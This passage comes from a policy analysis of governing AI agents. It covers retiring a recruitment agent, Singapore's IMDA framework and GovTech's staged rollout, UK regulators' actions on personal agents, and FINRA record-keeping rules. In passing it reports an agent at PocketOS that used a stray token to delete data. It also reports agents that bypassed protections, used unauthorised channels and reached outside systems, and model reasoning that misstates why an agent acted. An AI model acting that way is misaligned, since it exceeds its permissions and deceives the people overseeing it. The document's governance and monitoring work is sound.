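The log is complete only if both companies contribute to it. CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a customer that modifies a system to notify the original provider. An employer could add a paragraph to the agent's instructions without telling the provider, which would then keep comparing the agent's results with a baseline from before the change. The contract should require each company to tell the other about changes, and the software can help by saving a snapshot whenever anyone edits the instructions.

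### Retiring an agent

An employer that stops using an agent should first let it finish or hand over its open tasks, so that every applicant still gets an answer, then save a last snapshot, and only then revoke the agent's credentials. If the agent also held tokens for the applicant database, the calendar and the email service, the employer needs to revoke those as well as cancel the agent's own account, and a different supplier may have issued each one. The token that the PocketOS agent found had been created for another job and left in a file. The employer should therefore check the list of tools in every past snapshot, including tools it removed long ago, and confirm with each supplier that the old credentials no longer work.

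The next step is to clear the agent's memory. Once the agent has no more work to do, the employer will rarely have a reason to keep its notes about applicants and recruiters, and has to delete them from the live system, the snapshots and the provider's servers. If an applicant has an open complaint about a ranking that the memory may have influenced, the employer should instead preserve the relevant snapshot, restrict access to it and delete it when the case ends.

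Retiring the agent does not shorten the retention periods for its logs and technical documentation. If the agent makes its last ranking on June 29, 2029, the six-month minimum for that run's automatic logs ends on December 29, and the ten-year period for the technical documentation ends in January 2038. For most of those ten years, the agent will no longer exist and its model will be impossible to run.

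Employers will often want to pass the old agent's memory to its successor so that recruiters don't have to explain their preferences again. The transfer also passes on any drift the memory contains. The provider will have assessed the new agent with an empty memory or test data, so the inherited notes are a change the provider may not have foreseen in its assessment. The employer should transfer only the entries it has checked, and the provider should rerun its baseline tests afterwards.

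## Guidance from regulators in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States

The EU passed a new AI law, then postponed its main duties for AI agents used in hiring until December 2027. Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States mostly rely on existing laws to govern agents, and their regulators have published guidance on how firms should run them. Singapore's guidance covers daily operation in the most detail.

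### Singapore's voluntary framework

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The ministry launched it at Davos on January 22, 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, published version 1.5 on May 20 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

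IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts:

1. **Assess and bound the risks.** Before deployment, the organisation decides whether an agent suits the job and limits its tools, data and autonomy.
2. **Make people accountable.** It assigns responsibilities to named teams and suppliers, and decides which steps need a person's approval.
3. **Use technical controls.** It tests the agent, releases it gradually, monitors it and reviews changes.
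4. **Prepare the users.** It tells people what the agent can do and whom to contact when it fails, and trains staff so that they can still do the work without it.

The first part lists factors that raise the likelihood or the impact of a failure. Most of them apply to a recruitment agent, because it opens sensitive records, reads material from strangers and sends emails that nobody can retract.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, used three similar questions to sort its internal IT requests: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including those for password resets and access. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos treats the first group as fully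 reversible and audits a sample of it biweekly. That seems too generous for access requests, because the company can withdraw an employee's access to a payroll folder but she will still have read its contents.

### Limits on access

IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and enforcing this in the surrounding software. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of writing a prompt that forbids it. Like the six cyber agencies, IMDA also recommends a separate identity for each agent and a central register. The log should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

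Permissions should expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The token at PocketOS, which covered the whole account and was stored in an unrelated file, would not have met most of these requirements. But the rule of thumb does little to restrict the recruitment agent, because an HR manager may well be allowed to read absence records. The employer has to exclude those records because the task doesn't need them.

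A test by Google and several Singapore agencies supports removing unnecessary data rather than relying on the model to judge what to use. The testers had a computer-use agent fill in applications for social assistance and gave it some personal details the applications did not require. In a significant number of cases, the agent included them anyway. Judging by its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received.

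Terminal 3, a data privacy company, goes further with its payroll agent. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected area of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees. Before each monthly run, the HR director sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total payment, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This is the company's own description, but the design has a clear advantage over a prompt because an attacker who took control of the model would find no salaries in its context. A ranking agent is harder to build this way because it needs to read the CVs.

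### Approvals that people can actually give

IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes and irreversible steps, and unusual ones such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the agent should not proceed.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different default permissions for different actions. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. Network requests also need approval. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the effects in plain language. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier, it can ask again.

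At PocketOS, these defaults would have let the agent open the file containing the token. It would then have needed approval to run curl, unless somebody had already given it permanent permission. The extra check for suspicious commands might have caught a deletion sent through an approved curl command, but the case study has no figures on how well Tencent's software recognises such cases.

The May update also suggests that organisations track how often supervisors reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take. A recruiter who approves 200 shortlists without a change, spending ten seconds on each, is probably not reading them, but one who spends four minutes on each and changes nothing may have a good agent. The employer could learn more by adding a few shortlists with known mistakes and checking which recruiters find them.

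X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, requires human approval for shortlisting and final selection. It shows recruiters a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and trains them to expect mistakes about unusual careers. This is close to what the employer in the running example would need. But IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain its actions. The reasons shown for Tuesday's ranking could have included only experience and qualifications, even though the sick leave had lowered the applicant's position.

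### GovTech's phased rollout

IMDA recommends expanding an agent's use along three lines: who can use it, which tools it can call and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, limited all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It started with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, which it had tested for common failures and attacks, and added Claude Code in April 2026.

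| | First phase | Second phase, beginning in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech's own staff | Developers in other agencies, then vendors and contractors |
| Outside tools | No servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Approved servers, starting with the design tool Figma |
| Systems | Not critical infrastructure, with lower levels of data access | Case study gives no new limit |

During the first phase, GovTech began to set up central logging and a controlled route to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack the safeguards. It also found some controls too cumbersome. Developers can now choose a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without asking for approval each time. GovTech also dropped a requirement for complicated development containers. Where possible, it uses the sandboxes built into the coding tools, together with a gateway managed by Cloudflare.

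The order of the phases was sensible because a mistake in the first could affect only a limited set of systems, and the people most likely to notice it worked for the same organisation. But GovTech does not report how many incidents or blocked actions it saw, or what result would have made it delay the second phase. Changing sandboxes also moved part of the protection into products that their suppliers can update. A convenient control may still be safer than a strict one that developers work around, but GovTech gives no data on this either.

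An employer could use the same gradual rollout for a recruitment agent. Two experienced recruiters could first use the agent to schedule interviews. The agent could then rank applicants while the recruiters rank the same people independently, and only later be connected to the staff database. Before starting, the employer should write down how much disagreement it will accept at each stage. Without such a limit, it may end up approving the agent regardless of the results.

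### Alerts and changes

For monitoring, IMDA suggests recording the user's exchanges with the agent, its tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that an investigator can see where a failure began. Alerts can come from fixed limits, such as too many repeated tool calls within a set time, from statistical tests for unusual behaviour, or from other agents. The organisation should decide in advance how it will respond to each alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one should pause the agent until someone has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

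In the recruitment case, an attempt to open absence records could pause the run, while an unusually long run could go on a weekly list. That would keep the number of urgent alerts manageable. The framework sets no numerical thresholds or retention period, but it recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of failed runs. An organisation would have to reconcile this recommendation with people's right to have their data erased.

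The section on changes, which is new in the May version, recommends that organisations define what triggers a review. Triggers include a new model or tool, a change in the business, new legal requirements, and worse or unusual performance. The last of these also covers drift. Reviews then come in three sizes:

- Minor changes, such as refined prompts, can have a light review.
- Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review.
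- Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

Treating prompt changes as minor is risky, as the instruction to keep text short in Claude Code showed. An organisation should classify a change by its measured effect on results, since the number of words changed is a poor predictor of that effect.

### UK regulators and personal agents

UK regulators have recently focused on personal AI agents, which act for a consumer rather than a company. Four regulators coordinate their work on these agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, and Ofcom regulates communications.

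*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the four regulators' joint statement of October 30, sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents and how the regulators will work together as use grows. On November 16 they wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on this work and a statement of what the regulators expect from firms that bring such agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

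The first large test came eight days later, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The CMA (2026) said the same day that agents are subject to the same consumer protection rules as any other product. The supplier must describe the agent accurately, explain its risks and limits, and give people easy control over what it can access and do. The supplier's terms must match its marketing and must not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

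Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier and changed its terms and conditions after their discussions. The CMA says the changes made the terms fairer to consumers but does not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how much Meta conceded. The CMA will also review how Muse works in practice, and it has opened a form with the other three regulators for reporting problems with any agent. The form gives the CMA some evidence after the launch that does not come from the supplier, but it will probably miss harms that users cannot see, such as an agent passing on more data than it needs to.

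The ICO is looking at how agents behave as well as how firms describe them. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO has questioned the developers Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests, after reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems. The ICO announced this on October 8, along with data protection commitments from ten large AI developers. Those commitments mainly concern personal data used to train models, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). On agents, the ICO's technology director, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

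At the same time, the ICO opened a call for evidence that closed on November 20. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists security, logging and the question of who counts as controller among its six themes. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. A later article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), counts 30 requests for evidence, on subjects that include tamper-evident logs, six-part agent IDs and the isolation of one session from another. Someone investigating the PocketOS deletion would have wanted much of this information. So far, the ICO has only asked about these measures, and its questions do not themselves require a firm to keep tamper-evident logs.

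The ICO's November 13 report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), shows how the regulator applies existing law to agents in advertising. It covers accountability, user control, inferences about sensitive matters such as health, and assurance across the supply chain. It lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as still to come.

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published on November 23, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. This audience is wider than the banks and insurers the FCA normally supervises, which makes sense if a social media company's agent can compare loans or make payments. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

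The regulators had discussed business agents earlier in the year, in a foresight paper meant to inform debate about future policy. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes from it that agents need to produce auditable records, that firms should define when an agent must defer to a person, and that human involvement in significant decisions must be more than a formality. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that the paper described agents that initiate and coordinate long tasks with minimal approval as largely theoretical at the time.

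### What US brokerages must supervise and keep

The United States has no general guidance on agents comparable to Singapore's, and NIST's request for comments on agent security imposed no duties. The closest equivalent applies to one industry and comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can fine or expel firms.

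FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, covers agents in its section on generative AI. It warns that an agent may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give it, mishandle sensitive data or lack industry knowledge, and that a long series of steps can make an outcome hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider supervising each agent according to its type and scope. They could monitor which systems and data it uses, decide where a person has to be involved, track its actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when.

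The annual report creates no new requirements, but the rules it is based on are binding. A brokerage must have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to keep it within securities law, whether a person or a program does the work. SEC rules also require it to keep business communications for three years and certain core records, such as ledgers, for six. Both periods are much longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. The brokerage must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original. A hash chain supports this kind of protection.

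Suppose a brokerage's agent reads a client's account history, chooses a fund and emails her a recommendation. The brokerage must keep the email, but it is less clear whether it must keep the prompt and tool calls that led to the recommendation. The rules list types of business record, and an agent's trace is not one of them, though some of the trace might count as a business communication. A firm could therefore keep every email for three years and still be unable to explain why the agent chose that fund. If it followed FINRA's suggestion, it would also have the prompt and the model version.

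### Legal force, evidence and changes compared

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | US brokerages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary framework; general law still applies | Guidance on binding consumer, data protection and financial law | Suggestions from FINRA, backed by binding rules on supervision and records |
| Who keeps evidence | The deploying organisation, which should also ask suppliers for logging features | The firm responsible under each law; for personal data, the controller must be able to show that it complies | The brokerage, usually for three or six years, for the records the rules list |
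| When the agent changes | Review that depends on the risk of the change | Marketing and terms must still match the product; the controller must reconsider its impact assessment if the risk changes | Supervision must still be adequate; FINRA suggests recording model versions |

None of the three has a direct equivalent of the EU's rule that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a supplier replaced the model in a recruitment agent, Singapore's framework would suggest a full review but not require one. A British employer would have to reconsider its data protection assessment if the new model changed the risk to applicants, so it would first need to recognise that the risk had changed. In the United States, FINRA's rules would not apply to an ordinary employer.

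IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to restrict the agent's use or look for another product if these are missing. This is good advice for a large buyer, but a small employer has little bargaining power over a global software company, and a voluntary framework gives it no right to the logs.

### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies. Meta changed its terms before British consumers could use Muse, while the EU's main duties for hiring agents do not apply for another year. General law also applies to firms and their conduct, so a company cannot avoid it by calling its product an assistant instead of an agent, and legislators do not have to predict how the next product will be designed. An employer that ranks an applicant lower because of her sick leave may break data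 protection and equality law whether it used an agent, a spreadsheet or a junior recruiter.

A firm may still not know what that law requires it to build. A duty to process data fairly does not specify whether a firm must save each prompt, for how long, or how many runs it should review. Companies told the DRCF in discussions about agents that UK data protection rules can take a long time to navigate, and small organisations especially asked for clarity. The ICO's 30 requests suggest that the regulator is still working out some of the answers. Neely adds that the ICO has raised limits of the law with the government, because the way developers currently train large models makes compliance technically difficult. That problem concerns models more than agents, but by raising it the ICO admits that present law does not fit every case.

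Detailed guidance could solve much of this without a new statute. The ICO's planned code would fall between guidance and legislation, because it would explain existing duties but have a statutory basis. Singapore published a fairly specific framework and revised it four months later, which is much harder to do with legislation. Such a framework is less useful against a firm that ignores it.

Early supervision also depends on firms telling regulators about products before launch. The regulators could negotiate with Meta because it told them about Muse in advance, but in their letter to ministers they complain that other firms have been less open. Wiggin, a law firm, reports that the DRCF has suggested releasing new capabilities in stages so that they can be monitored in real time. GovTech could impose staged release on its own developers. A regulator that first hears of a product on launch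 day is too late to arrange this, although it can still investigate and act against the firm if it has broken the law.

Some critics want the government to do more than the regulators can. Loosemore argues that ministers should set rules for agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, because otherwise large technology companies will set the norms. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which campaigners and experts sent to the prime minister, calls for AI regulation based on human rights, including the right to an effective remedy. The letter covers AI in general and offers no evidence on agents, but remedies are also weak where agents are involved. A rejected job applicant in Britain can ask the employer for her personal data and complain to the ICO, but neither helps much if nobody saved the prompt.

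There is little evidence yet on whether either approach works. Neely stressed in October that the ICO had made enquiries and obtained commitments, but had imposed no penalties and found nobody in breach. The CMA's November statement describes changed terms and continuing discussions but no finding against Meta. FINRA's annual report contains advice but does not measure how many brokerages follow it.

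Singapore has more evidence of what organisations do in practice, but companies and agencies supplied their own case studies, and IMDA does not report how many organisations use the framework. GovTech began its rollout three months before the framework existed, so its experience shows that a large organisation can introduce agents in stages, but not that the framework led anyone to do so.
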